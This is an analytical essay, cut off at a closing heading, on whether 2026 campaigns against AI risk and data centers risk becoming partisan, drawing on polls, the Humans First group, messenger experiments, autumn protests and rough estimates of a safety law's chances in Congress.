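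During 2026, people in many states opposed data centers by going to meetings, suing and campaigning against officials. Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, learned that a company planned to build a data center 300 yards from their home and use more than four million gallons of water a day. They call themselves hard-core Republicans and support Trump. Bart Snyder went to court to stop the project and paid for a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported it. He told the New York Times that he would work with anyone who opposed data centers, whatever their party.

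Penta Group cites a later Heatmap News poll in which 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported a national moratorium on data centers. That 11-point gap is about the same size as the one in December. The December net support scores of +15 and −5 are 20 points apart, but a one-point shift from support to opposition changes net support by two points. If equal shares of each party were unsure, a 20-point difference in net support would mean a gap of about 10 points in the share opposed.

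As data centers became prominent, opposition seems to have risen in both parties, while the gap between them stayed about the same. The size of the change is uncertain because one poll asked about a local project and the other about a national moratorium. But a majority of Republicans supported stopping construction, which is the opposite of what a backlash would produce.

On November 3, 2026, seven weeks after Trump's post about a conspiracy, voters decided local measures to restrict data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

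These results are weaker evidence about party than they appear. In a county where Republicans cast 60% of the votes, a measure can pass with the support of just over one Republican in six if everyone else votes for it. The places that held votes were also not typical, since someone there had to be angry enough to get a measure onto the ballot. The polls are better evidence about Republicans, though the ballot results do show that the opposition was strong enough to win.

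Republican opponents of data centers were not clearly defying Trump, either. Earlier in the year he had issued a proclamation that technology companies must pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure their data centers need. A voter worried about electricity bills could take that to mean Trump agreed with them.

### Does it depend on the harm being local?

Arguments about local harm might stay nonpartisan for several reasons. A family can compare its electricity bills or check the level of its pond without relying on a senator's opinion. County officials, who seldom appear on national news, often make the decision. And keeping a building out of Wolcott doesn't sound like surrendering to China, because the company can build somewhere else.

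AI risk has none of these advantages. People can't see loss of control coming from where they live, so they have to decide whose warning to believe, and party cues have the most influence on that kind of decision. The remedy is national or international, and the objection about China applies to it directly.

Penta Group similarly argues that the parties agree on physical questions about AI and diverge on abstract ones, but its figures hardly support this. The partisan gap is 11 points both on where to build data centers and on whom to blame for electricity costs, 12 on requiring a safety review before companies release new models, 13 on trust in the government to regulate AI, and 14 on worry about losing one's own job. These gaps come from separate polls, so differences of one to three points between them could easily be chance. The gap on the safety review, the question closest to AI risk,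 is almost the same as the gap on where to build data centers.

The proposed moratorium is national, and few voters in December had heard of a data center planned for their own community. Many of the Republicans who later supported a moratorium were therefore probably not reacting to a local threat. That weakens the idea that people must feel the harm themselves before they will ignore party loyalty.

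The reasons people gave may matter more. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, criticises data centers for using too much water, while James Fishback, a Republican who ran for governor of Florida, called for a ban on building them. Their supporters can oppose the same data center without agreeing about the environment or liking each other. A proposed pause on frontier AI might similarly unite people with different concerns, such as parents worried about chatbots and workers worried about their jobs. Leicht objected to a popular movement on the grounds that such allies would take it over.

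People can oppose a data center without having any view about whether AI could escape human control. If they want cheaper electricity, a company could satisfy them by building its own power plant, without any treaty on AI. Pollsters could measure how much the two concerns overlap by asking the same people about both. If Republicans who oppose data centers were no more worried about losing control of AI than other Republicans, the coalition against data centers would be of little use to people campaigning about AI risk, even if it won in many counties.

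## Does it matter who the protesters appear to be?

Protesters can influence what the public learns about them by choosing who speaks for them and which groups march beside them. If Republicans judge a warning about AI by who gives it, campaigners might keep the issue out of party politics by choosing those people well. The choice matters much less if opponents would call any protest left-wing, whoever led it. Researchers have tested in experiments whether Republicans judge warnings by who gives them, though not warnings about AI. In 2026 a campaign group called Humans First put a well-known Trump supporter in charge, which was a rough test of whether opponents would still call it left-wing.

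### What people think of activists

Many people who agree with activists don't want to be like them. In pilot studies, Nadia Bashir and four colleagues found that Canadian students and Americans recruited online pictured a typical feminist or environmentalist as militant, eccentric and unhygienic. The researchers then tested whether this stereotype makes activists less persuasive.

Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, describes an experiment in which undergraduates read about either a feminist who took part in rallies or one who preferred gentler methods, such as social fundraising events. They then all read the same article about the obstacles women face, supposedly by that feminist. Students who thought the author went to rallies were more likely to see her as militant or eccentric and had weaker intentions to support women's rights themselves.

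The other experiment tested how 140 Americans responded to an environmentalist. *A Social Identity Analysis of Climate Change and Environmental Attitudes and Behaviors* describes the experiment's typical environmentalist as someone who organised rallies against harmful chemicals. Participants again found the typical activist less inspiring, partly because they didn't want to associate with him.

In one experiment, everyone read the same article, so the difference in their responses must come from what they believed about its author. But the experiment compared two kinds of activist, so it doesn't show whether an article by someone who goes to rallies is worse for the cause than no article at all.

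"Militant" and "eccentric" are not party labels either. If Democrats and Republicans share the stereotype, it would make protesters less persuasive to both, and the partisan gap would stay the same. Extreme tactics also made protesters less persuasive to both parties in the experiments on the activist's dilemma. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes later work by Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel (2023) in which stereotypes varied between activists and some were positive.

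### Unexpected messengers

An unexpected messenger is a speaker whose politics would lead the audience to expect the opposite message. A Trump supporter who wants strict rules for AI companies, for example, might persuade Republicans who would dismiss the same message from a Democrat.

*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on COVID-19 vaccines. By October 2021, 91% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans had been vaccinated. Donald Trump had recommended the vaccine on Fox News, but had done little to publicise this. The researchers cut news clips of his recommendation into a 27-second advertisement and spent just under $100,000 showing it on YouTube. Among counties where fewer than half of people were vaccinated, they randomly chose 1,014 to get the ad.

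They had a good reason to choose Trump. In a survey that August and September, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in his advice on the vaccine. Only 23% had as much confidence in their own doctor, and 11% in the scientific community.

The ad seemed to add 103 vaccinations in the average county, or about one for each dollar spent. But the usual margin of error runs from about 50 fewer vaccinations to about 260 more, so the ad may have had no effect. The result passed only a looser test, which Larsen and colleagues chose because they expected the ad to raise vaccination. When they measured vaccination as a share of the population and gave larger counties more weight, the result failed that test too.

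The ad also seemed to work better where Trump was less dominant. The estimated effect was 259 vaccinations higher in counties where he had won less than about 69% of the vote than where he had won more, which implies almost no effect in his strongest counties. Friends and neighbours there who opposed the vaccine may have influenced people more than the ad did. Larsen and colleagues also point out that they tested no other speaker, so people may have responded to a good ad rather than to Trump.

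Other experiments had conflicting results on how much Trump himself added. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) studied 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched him endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they intended to get it. But *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* found only mixed evidence that he was especially persuasive to conservatives.

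A messenger who persuades one party can alienate the other. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports on an October 2020 survey in which nearly 15,000 Americans said whether they would take a hypothetical vaccine. Most were told that a particular person or institution had endorsed it. Trump's endorsement made strong Republicans more willing and Democrats less willing, and lowered willingness by nine points overall. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, raised it by more than five points, with no clear difference between the parties.

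Democrats were generally the more willing party that year, so Trump's endorsement probably narrowed the gap between the parties but made the vaccine less popular. The same could happen with AI. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans are worried, and a conservative leader's campaign changes both figures to 60%. The partisan gap disappears, but if the parties are the same size, overall concern falls from 65% to 60%.

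Fauci's advantage did not last. Trump turned on him after losing the election, and by April 2021 Fauci's endorsement no longer helped among people who were still unvaccinated. This was a different, more reluctant group, so Trump's attacks may not be the reason. Still, AI researchers could also start out as experts trusted by both parties and lose that position once politicians attack them. The safest messages in these experiments had no political endorser. Facts about the virus and the vaccines either moved supporters of both parties by similar amounts or had little effect on anyone.

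### Protesters who go home when their party wins

Protesters' political identity also affects how long they keep protesting. The American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan shrank after Barack Obama became president, even though he kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan. *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (Heaney and Rojas, 2011) used 5,398 surveys of demonstrators at antiwar protests between 2007 and 2009.

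According to the University of Michigan's summary, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), 37% of the antiwar demonstrators were Democrats and 16% belonged to third parties in January 2009, the month Obama took office. By November, 19% were Democrats and 34% belonged to third parties.

These shares suggest how large the loss was. If the number of third-party members stayed the same, their share could only have risen from 16% to 34% if the crowd shrank by about half, and the number of Democrats would have fallen by about three-quarters. If some third-party members also stopped coming, the losses were larger.

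Democrats who disliked Republicans had been more likely to attend antiwar rallies, so many had probably come to oppose President Bush as much as the wars. The coalitions that remained were smaller and more radical. Heaney and Rojas (2015) accept in *Social Movements in a Polarized America*, the closing chapter of a later book, that activists were also worn out and that money was scarce after the financial crisis. But Democratic activists, organisations and donors left in disproportionate numbers, which neither exhaustion nor lack of money explains.

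An AI movement whose members mostly dislike Trump could lose those members in the same way if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028, even if the new president did nothing about AI. The antiwar case also suggests that Republicans will be hard to mobilise while their own party holds the White House. Humans First tried to overcome this by choosing a leader whose loyalty to Trump would be hard to question.

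### How Humans First became conservative

Humans First began inside the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works on AI risk. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of the group's origins. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, said talks with CAIS about creating the group started in summer 2025. Allen doubts that AI will ruin humanity, but found the warnings compelling enough to build a movement on. In January 2026 two people from CAIS incorporated the group, and CAIS gave it a loan.

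The group launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan organisation with a left and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left wing, and Amy Kremer led the right. Kremer was an early Tea Party organiser and co-founded Women for Trump. She also helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she took no part in the attack.

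Humans First held town halls around the country, beginning in Florida, where it supported Republican governor Ron DeSantis's bill to require a parent's permission for children to use companion chatbots. Late in the month it met in a Manhattan church. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that nearly 75 people with many different political views came. Spitfire News said the audience appeared liberal and some people wore merchandise for New York's socialist mayor. All three organisers who spoke had a background on the left, while Allen sat at the back.

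Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, called Humans First "a censorship power play" in a post that got more than 21 million views. He was sharing *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in The Dossier by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. Schachtel argued that effective altruists on the left had built Humans First to sell AI regulation to conservatives. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, shared Sacks's post and called the essay "troubling".

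The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer exactly a month after the meeting. The left wing started to become a separate organisation, and McCoy later left. Allen, who wanted to belong to neither side, also left.

In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a letter organised by Kremer. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that the letter asked the president to test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies released them. Trump's order the next month let companies refuse a government review.

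Humans First then turned to data centers. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) describes its plan for a day of protest on July 18, mainly for conservatives but open to anyone. The protest website listed the dangers as secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise. It did not list loss of control of AI, although Kremer's announcement mentioned "dangerous AI systems". This was close to what Leicht had warned of, other grievances taking over a safety movement.

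### Kremer's explanation and her critics'

Kremer gave practical reasons for the relaunch. She told the Washington Examiner that the left and the right speak and organise in completely different ways. She told Transformer that people in a movement have to trust one another, and that her supporters would not trust people who had wanted Harris to win.

Transformer's reporter thinks the accusations from Sacks and others also contributed significantly. The attack came a month before the relaunch, which is consistent with that view. The two explanations can both be true, because an accusation of being secretly left-wing does more damage to a group whose conservative supporters already distrust their partners.

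The relaunch did not end the accusations. In a June Daily Wire article, *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien pointed to organisers with left-wing backgrounds and to the group's use of Action Network, a platform for progressive campaigns. Berrien also treated the group's nonpartisan label as a retreat from its conservative branding, but the group had used that label before it adopted the branding.

Other conservatives objected to Kremer herself. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of the industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future, compared her to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. A Tea Party organiser does not reassure people who favour free markets and dislike street politics.

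The charge of astroturf is partly right. CAIS set up Humans First and lent it money, and by early 2024 CAIS had received more than $10.5 million from a large funder of effective altruism, now called Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, backs that funder. Kremer said that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years and that her group had taken none of his money. But Humans First had not repaid the loan by the summer, and she would not disclose its size. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.)

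However, astroturf requires a hidden sponsor. Organisers told NBC News and Spitfire News about CAIS in March, though Schachtel complained that the group's website left out its founders. Some of the critics also had an interest in the dispute. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, and the Innovation Council campaigns for Trump's AI policy.

### The July protests

One of the protests on July 18 was in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where residents were already fighting a data center planned by the company CoreWeave. Renee Spaziani, who helped to organise it, knew little about Humans First and learned of Kremer's connection to January 6 from a journalist that day. Some progressives had emailed her beforehand with concerns about the group's conservative ties.

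More than 30 people came to the protest. Those who spoke to Transformer included Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties, and few knew more about Humans First than its name. A *New York Post* writer at the same protest thought the crowd looked like "mostly lefties", according to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*. The New Republic's writer disagreed.

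Critics cited the protests as further evidence against the group. Curtis (2026), in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, called the group's conservative label a lie. The article drew on a Fox News review, which found that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party had organised one of the protests and that people at another carried signs against ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. It also reported that turnout was low at five of the protests.

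Humans First had invited local groups to sign up on their own, so it had little control over who organised a protest in its name. Any movement that wants large and varied crowds has this problem, because opponents can pick out whichever participants suit their argument. The conservative label may have made it worse, because a Green Party chapter that would surprise no one at a nonpartisan protest looks like evidence of deceit at a conservative one.

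The label still brought some benefits. Curtis complained that Axios, The Hill and The Guardian all called the group conservative. Through that coverage, many readers who had never heard of the group learned that conservatives were protesting. Kremer also met lawmakers in Washington and gathered signatures from Trump's allies, which McCoy would have found difficult. No poll has measured whether any of this changed Republican voters' views of AI, or whether many of them heard the accusations.

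The mixed leadership lasted about a month in public, but a mixed crowd still turned out three months later under a conservative banner. People in Kenilworth could judge the data center for themselves, so they did not need to trust Kremer. Supporters of an AI treaty would have to rely much more on what the campaign's leaders told them, so disagreements among those leaders could matter more.

One case can't show what the relaunch caused, because the group changed its label and its main subject within a few months while also becoming more active. A nonpartisan group organising the same protests might have attracted as many attacks.

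### The marches of autumn 2026

The protests of autumn 2026 varied widely in how much they tied AI risk to other causes. In London, PauseAI's rally on November 21 kept to a narrow demand, while the "March Against The Machines" two weeks later covered much of the left's agenda. The table compares them with the Stop the AI Race rally in San Francisco in September and the American walkout in October.

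| Protest | Reported size | Main demands | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, September 17 | About two dozen | A conditional pause by the AI companies | None reported |
| National walkout, United States, October 20 | Not known | A "freeze" on AI | Women's March, Sunrise Movement, Stop the AI Race and others |
| PauseAI, London, November 21 | Hundreds, or about 1,000 | A moratorium on advanced AI | None reported |
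| March Against The Machines, London, December 5 | Hundreds | Regulation of AI, democratic control, limits on data centers | Extinction Rebellion, Pull The Plug, a senior member of the Good Law Project |

The day after the San Francisco rally, a small group marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the AI race. The conservative article *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets* called the protests contrived, put "protests" in quotation marks, and mocked the marchers' warnings of human extinction as apocalyptic. It did so even though no climate group marched with them and they were raising the danger that worries AI researchers most.

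The article's headline called the panic manufactured and didn't call it left-wing. But mockery can work as a party cue without mentioning either party, because a conservative who reads the article on a conservative site learns that people on their side look down on the protesters.

PauseAI's British protests stayed close to the researchers' warnings. In September, its supporters gathered outside Downing Street, the prime minister's office, after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, as IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported. At the November rally, people carried placards saying it was not too late to regulate, according to *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, which put the crowd in the hundreds. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street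 Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts it at around 1,000. Even the lower estimate may be larger than PauseAI's previous record of about 300, set in London in February.

The December march had a much clearer political identity. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* objects to misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work, environmental damage, and the harm AI does to women, racialised people and trans people. It invites marchers to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Its complaints do not include extinction or loss of control, though Mills saw placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us". Giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led the procession.

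Someone on the left may find that list more persuasive than a warning about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a randomised study of 3,467 British adults, in which human extinction was the least effective of several AI harms at making people willing to act. Campaigners therefore have a reason to add other causes, but the public can also infer something about the campaigners' politics from each one. In the Zika experiment, linking the virus to global warming made traditionalists less worried about Zika without making egalitarians more worried.

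American climate activists are also taking up AI as an issue. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) reports that their movement has found new energy in local fights against data centers while action on climate change has stalled. *Everybody Hates Data Centers* (Messersmith-Glavin, 2026) describes anarchists and union activists alongside disgruntled Trump supporters at the same protests. Conservatives may come to see opposition to data centers as disguised climate politics, but in 2026 polls, most Republicans supported a moratorium.

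### Nobody has counted the protesters by party

No published survey appears to show how participants in the AI protests of 2026 vote. Reporters' impressions are a poor substitute. In Manhattan and again in Kenilworth, two observers disagreed about the politics of the same crowd. Clothes and signs also show the views of only those who choose to display them, so a crowd can look more partisan than it is.

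Using Heaney and Rojas's method, volunteers could cheaply survey the politics of a march by giving every fifth person a short questionnaire about party, past votes and reasons for coming. With 100 answers, the estimated share of Democrats would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a mixed crowd from an almost entirely Democratic one. Repeating the survey after a change of president would show whether AI protest depends on dislike of Trump.

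A survey of the marchers might not help the campaigners' image, because opponents would quote the figure if most turned out to be Democrats. But organisers would learn whether the marchers were mostly from one party, and whether inviting conservative speakers was changing who came.

### Would opponents apply a label anyway?

Probably no choice of leader would have stopped opponents from calling Humans First left-wing. Few activists have stronger pro-Trump credentials than Kremer, but critics turned from her to the people who had incorporated the group, the software it used and the strangers at its protests.

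But people don't believe every accusation, and the critics of Humans First had real facts to point to, including the CAIS loan. A group with fewer such links would give critics less to use, while a march with an anti-racist bloc and a climate bloc would give them far more. In the nanotechnology study, people's views of the technology changed according to whether the experts on each side seemed to share their values. Macy and colleagues' experiments suggest that early supporters from one party can attract more people from that party and keep others away.

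The protesters' apparent identity therefore probably affects how fast the issue becomes partisan, even if it can't prevent that. The size of the effect is unclear. The vaccine experiments suggest that an unexpected messenger has a modest effect at best, and may lose support on the other side. In New Jersey, the conservative ties of Humans First worried the progressives who wrote to Spaziani.

An experiment could test whether a conservative leader helps a protest group keep Republicans' trust when it is accused of being left-wing. Researchers would show Republicans a news report about a peaceful march on AI risk. Half would read that a Tea Party organiser led it, and half that a climate activist did. Half of each group would also read a conservative commentator's claim that the march was a left-wing front. If the claim reduced trust in the protesters less when the Tea Party organiser led the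 march, that would suggest a conservative leader offers some protection. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the two drops in trust, the researchers would need about 780 Republicans for each of the four versions of the report, or roughly 3,100 in all. They should also question Democrats, in case the Tea Party organiser lost more support among them than she gained among Republicans.

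## Is party division too high a price for public attention?

People who fear advanced AI disagree about how much party division they would accept in exchange for public attention. Some would keep the subject quiet and leave it to experts. Others would protest however the parties respond, because they think silence helps AI companies. Some want attention but would recruit politicians from both parties first, and a few would let the Democrats take up the cause.

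### The case for quiet

Leicht's *Seductive Salience* makes the fullest case for avoiding attention. Leicht argues that once voters care about some part of AI policy, the outcome depends less on the policy than on how voters feel about prices, jobs or the president. Politicians fit a prominent issue into the fight they were already having. Bernie Sanders, for example, treats AI as another case of unaccountable corporations. Leicht thinks the AI bill from Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would not work and has almost no chance of passing.

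Imprecision matters most where a slightly wrong law could do harm. Heavy rules on releasing powerful models, for example, might lead companies to keep those models for their own use, where the public has less control over them. Leicht also doubts that a mass movement could change its demands as fast as the technology changes. A movement that formed around a pause at GPT-4's level would now be asking for something unworkable. Leicht grants that popular pressure is good at stopping things. The people who defeated the ban on state AI laws only had to agree that they disliked it.

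Voters might reasonably object to being left out of a decision that could kill them. Leicht answers that elected officials are entitled to look for a solution first, and that voters can judge the result at the next presidential election. That answer is fair if the officials produce something by then.

Congress sometimes passes bills with support from both parties when few people are watching, a pattern Bazelon and Yglesias called "Secret Congress" in the newsletter Slow Boring in 2021. Members of the minority party can then vote for a bill without giving the president a visible victory. Late in 2020, Congress approved a cut in hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and $35 billion for clean energy research, but hardly anyone called the legislation a climate bill.

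Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* suggests the causation may run the other way, since bills that nobody opposes might have passed with or without attention. The 2021 infrastructure law got heavy coverage and still passed the Senate with votes from both parties.

ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counts 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from defence authorization acts and apply to national security. Congress can therefore legislate on AI without much public attention, but these laws are poor evidence that it would restrain AI companies that way.

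### What companies gain from quiet

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how governments in Europe and Japan set the rules for corporate takeovers, a subject few voters follow. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010) sums up the result as "business power goes down as political salience goes up." According to *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021), this is partly because governments often refer obscure questions to expert committees, and companies employ or appoint many of the experts. This is awkward for anyone who wants experts to settle AI policy, because so many people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them.

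Public attention can overcome a party's opposition to a bill, as it did with the Dodd–Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. Grossmann (2026) interviewed Culpepper and Taeku Lee about the case in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* Republicans were blocking the bill when a Senate hearing exposed emails in which Goldman Sachs staff disparaged an investment they were selling to clients. Republicans disliked the bill as much as before, but they didn't want to defend Goldman Sachs on television, and their opposition collapsed within days. *Frankensteins Bills*, a study of the text of American legislation, similarly found that lobbying money had no effect on issues with high salience.

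Many campaigners conclude that they should seek public attention and accept the risk of party division. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that years of private meetings left a vacuum, which lobbyists and populists filled. Alexander McCoy, then at Humans First, told Transformer that Congress would act on AI regardless, and that the groups that organised would shape the law. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, blames policy groups for worrying about respectability when most lawmakers and voters have never heard the case that AI could cause extinction. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* complains that almost no major safety organisation had tried activism or coalition-building.

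In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner argues that the opportunity a disaster creates is lost unless a movement keeps up the pressure, which is why Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to little change relative to the size of the problem. On this view, people who wait for an AI accident to persuade Congress will be too late to organise when it comes.

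But Culpepper's later work with Lee gives less support to protest that divides the parties. They showed people news that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming while the company stressed the uncertainty. Readers in Britain, France and Germany wanted more climate regulation, but in the United States only Democrats did. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Americans in both parties agreed that its founder had committed fraud. But left-leaning outlets blamed weak regulation, right-leaning ones blamed the founder's morals, and their audiences tended to agree. Culpepper concluded in 2021 that attention weakens business only when people get the same news.

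Public attention therefore seems to work best against an industry before the parties have divided. The evidence also comes from scandals, which expose misconduct, and marches usually don't do that. Culpepper was hopeful about AI in a June 2026 interview, *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (Kempf, 2026). He thought the public wanted guardrails and the elite did not, and that unlikely coalitions could form as a result.

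### Both parties or one

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* defends public attention to AI risk, provided neither party comes to own the issue. It argues that AI safety organisations should keep quiet about unrelated causes, endorse nobody except perhaps over AI safety itself, and cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

One reader replied that AI safety should have joined the left, which already distrusts the industry. The reader argued that researchers who kept their distance from the left went to work for AI companies and helped them race. garrison's argument that partisan backing does little harm to a popular cause lends some support to this view. A party that adopts an issue can also make it one of the few subjects its leaders spend time on, which scattered allies can't do.

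The author answered that much of the left considers AI a scam, which is nearly the opposite of thinking it might end the world. The author added that Republicans would hold power until at least 2028, so anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years needs their support. That is a strong reply, even for people who dislike Republicans. Another reader doubted that the issue would divide left from right, and expected it to divide nationalists from internationalists instead.

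Europe's experience gives some support for relying on a party, but Americans can't easily copy it. In the late 1990s, campaigners against genetically modified crops had Green parties as allies in several national governments, and the European Union stopped approving new crops for some years. A small party in a coalition can win a policy without turning half the country against it. In the United States, campaigners could rely only on the two major parties, which voters already love or hate.

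### Does partisanship block laws?

Jeffrey Heninger, whose history of the environmental movement blames its choice of allies for the party split, also found that becoming partisan had not helped the movement. In 1990, more than 70% of each party's supporters wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next twenty years, Republican support fell steeply while Democratic support stayed about level, so total support fell. Congress passed most of the major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but it never ratified four others that presidents signed between 1989 and 2001.

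AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* adds that executive policy became unstable. For example, Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it and Biden rejoined it.

Some of this decline would probably have happened anyway, because Congress only needs to create a framework for clean air once, and a limit on carbon emissions costs far more than most of what Congress passed in the 1970s. But total support for environmental spending did not rise, which counts against the hope that a partisan fight wins more people than it loses.

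The main counterexample is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which Democrats passed without any Republican votes. *Glass Half Full* (Bermel, 2026) notes that both sides described it as the largest climate investment in American history. It created or expanded 20 tax credits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025).

Three years later, Republicans passed a law of their own that undid much of it. The credits for electric cars ended in September 2025 and those for home energy improvements at the end of that year, though EESI says some credits survived relatively intact. Sources disagree about the rest of the money. Bermel writes that the law cancelled the vast majority of the grant and loan programmes, while *What We Know About Trump’s Impact on Clean Energy* says direct funding remains almost completely intact. They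 may be measuring different things, because cancelling a programme doesn't necessarily recover money that agencies have already committed.

A climate law passed by one party can do lasting good even if it is short-lived, because solar farms keep working after their subsidies end. But if Congress repealed a limit on training dangerous AI systems, a company could start a forbidden training run the same day. Repeal is not certain, though. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which Democrats passed alone, outlasted years of Republican attempts to get rid of it. Dodd–Frank, which had only a few Republican votes, mostly survived too, but a 2018 law exempted some banks from its stricter rules, including Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023.

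*Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee, 2026) has the best figures on how often a party succeeds alone. It lists 312 priorities of the majority parties in Congress from 1985 to 2024, of which 152 became law. Only 14% of those laws, or about 21, passed without significant support from the minority. For 54% of the laws, the majority began with a strongly partisan proposal and then gave up contentious parts to win votes. So party division at the start often leads to a weaker law rather than no law.

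Curry and Lee count only seven cases since 2009 in which a party got its way on a party-line vote. In all seven, one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Six depended on special procedures that avoid the Senate's sixty-vote requirement. The usual one, budget reconciliation, is for taxes and spending. It worked for clean energy credits, but a party could not readily use it to license AI models or require safety tests. A treaty is harder still, because ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate. People who want an international pause therefore have the least to gain from a one-party strategy.

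### A worked comparison

The numbers below are rough guesses about a serious AI safety law during a single two-year Congress. The law's chance of passing is the chance that it reaches a final vote multiplied by the chance that it passes that vote.

| Situation | Reaches a final vote | Passes if it does | Becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, with support in both parties | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Prominent, with support in both parties | 40% | 50% | 20% |
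| Prominent, with the parties divided | 40% | 15% | 6% |

Data on how often bills pass make these guesses less arbitrary. ScienceBlog reports that fewer than 5% of bills become law, while Curry and Lee's figures imply that about half of the majority party's priorities do. About 7% of those priorities became law without much minority support, although many of the others were never divisive.

On these numbers, attention is worth having even if it divides the parties, but only just. Attention makes a vote eight times as likely, but that gain is lost if division cuts the bill's chance of passing the vote from 80% to below 10%. The advantage over a quiet bill would also disappear if the quiet bill had a 7.5% chance of reaching a vote instead of 5%.

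The quality of the law could also reverse the answer. If Leicht is right and quiet negotiation produces a law twice as useful as the cruder one, a 4% chance of getting it is worth as much as an 8% chance of the cruder one. If Culpepper is right and companies write the negotiated law, it might be only half as useful as the cruder one, and the 4% chance would be worth 2%. Their disagreement affects the answer more than any plausible error in the estimates of division.

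The comparison also depends on how long the law must last. Suppose a shared law stays in force for as long as the danger does, and a one-party law lasts four years. If the danger lasts ten years, the one-party law covers 40% of it, which reduces its value from 6% to 2.4%, below the shared law's 4%. The two are equal if the danger lasts six years. Someone who expects the danger to end in three years has no reason to worry about repeal.

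Short timelines also make it more important who holds power now. Trump's term runs until January 2029. If AI safety became a Democratic cause while he was still rejecting it, a bill's chance of getting a vote might fall to 10%, and its chance of passing that vote to 5%, for an overall chance of 0.5%. If Democrats then won the presidency and both houses of Congress, a 40% chance of a vote and a 30% chance of passing would give 12%. So a one-party strategy works best in the narrow case where the party is about to take power and the danger comes soon after. For someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 or 2028, division leaves legislation almost no chance of passing, even though opponents would have little time to repeal it.

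In late 2026, campaigners could mostly no longer keep AI out of public view. Technical standards might still pass unnoticed, but voters were already hearing about AI from the president. The practical question was whether more protest would add enough attention to justify a higher risk of division. Suppose the chance of a vote is 40% and the parties are as likely to divide as not. Using the table's figures, the chance of a law is 13%, halfway between 20% if the parties don't divide and 6% if they do. If protest raised the chance of a vote to 42%, it would make a law more likely unless it also raised the chance of division by more than about four percentage points.

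A march of a few hundred people probably changes both numbers by much less than that, but the ratio is still useful. Raising the chance of a vote by one percentage point makes up for raising the chance of division by about two, so a protest can do some partisan damage and still be worth holding. It can't be worth holding if nobody outside the movement hears about it except through hostile commentators.

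### Which precautions have evidence behind them

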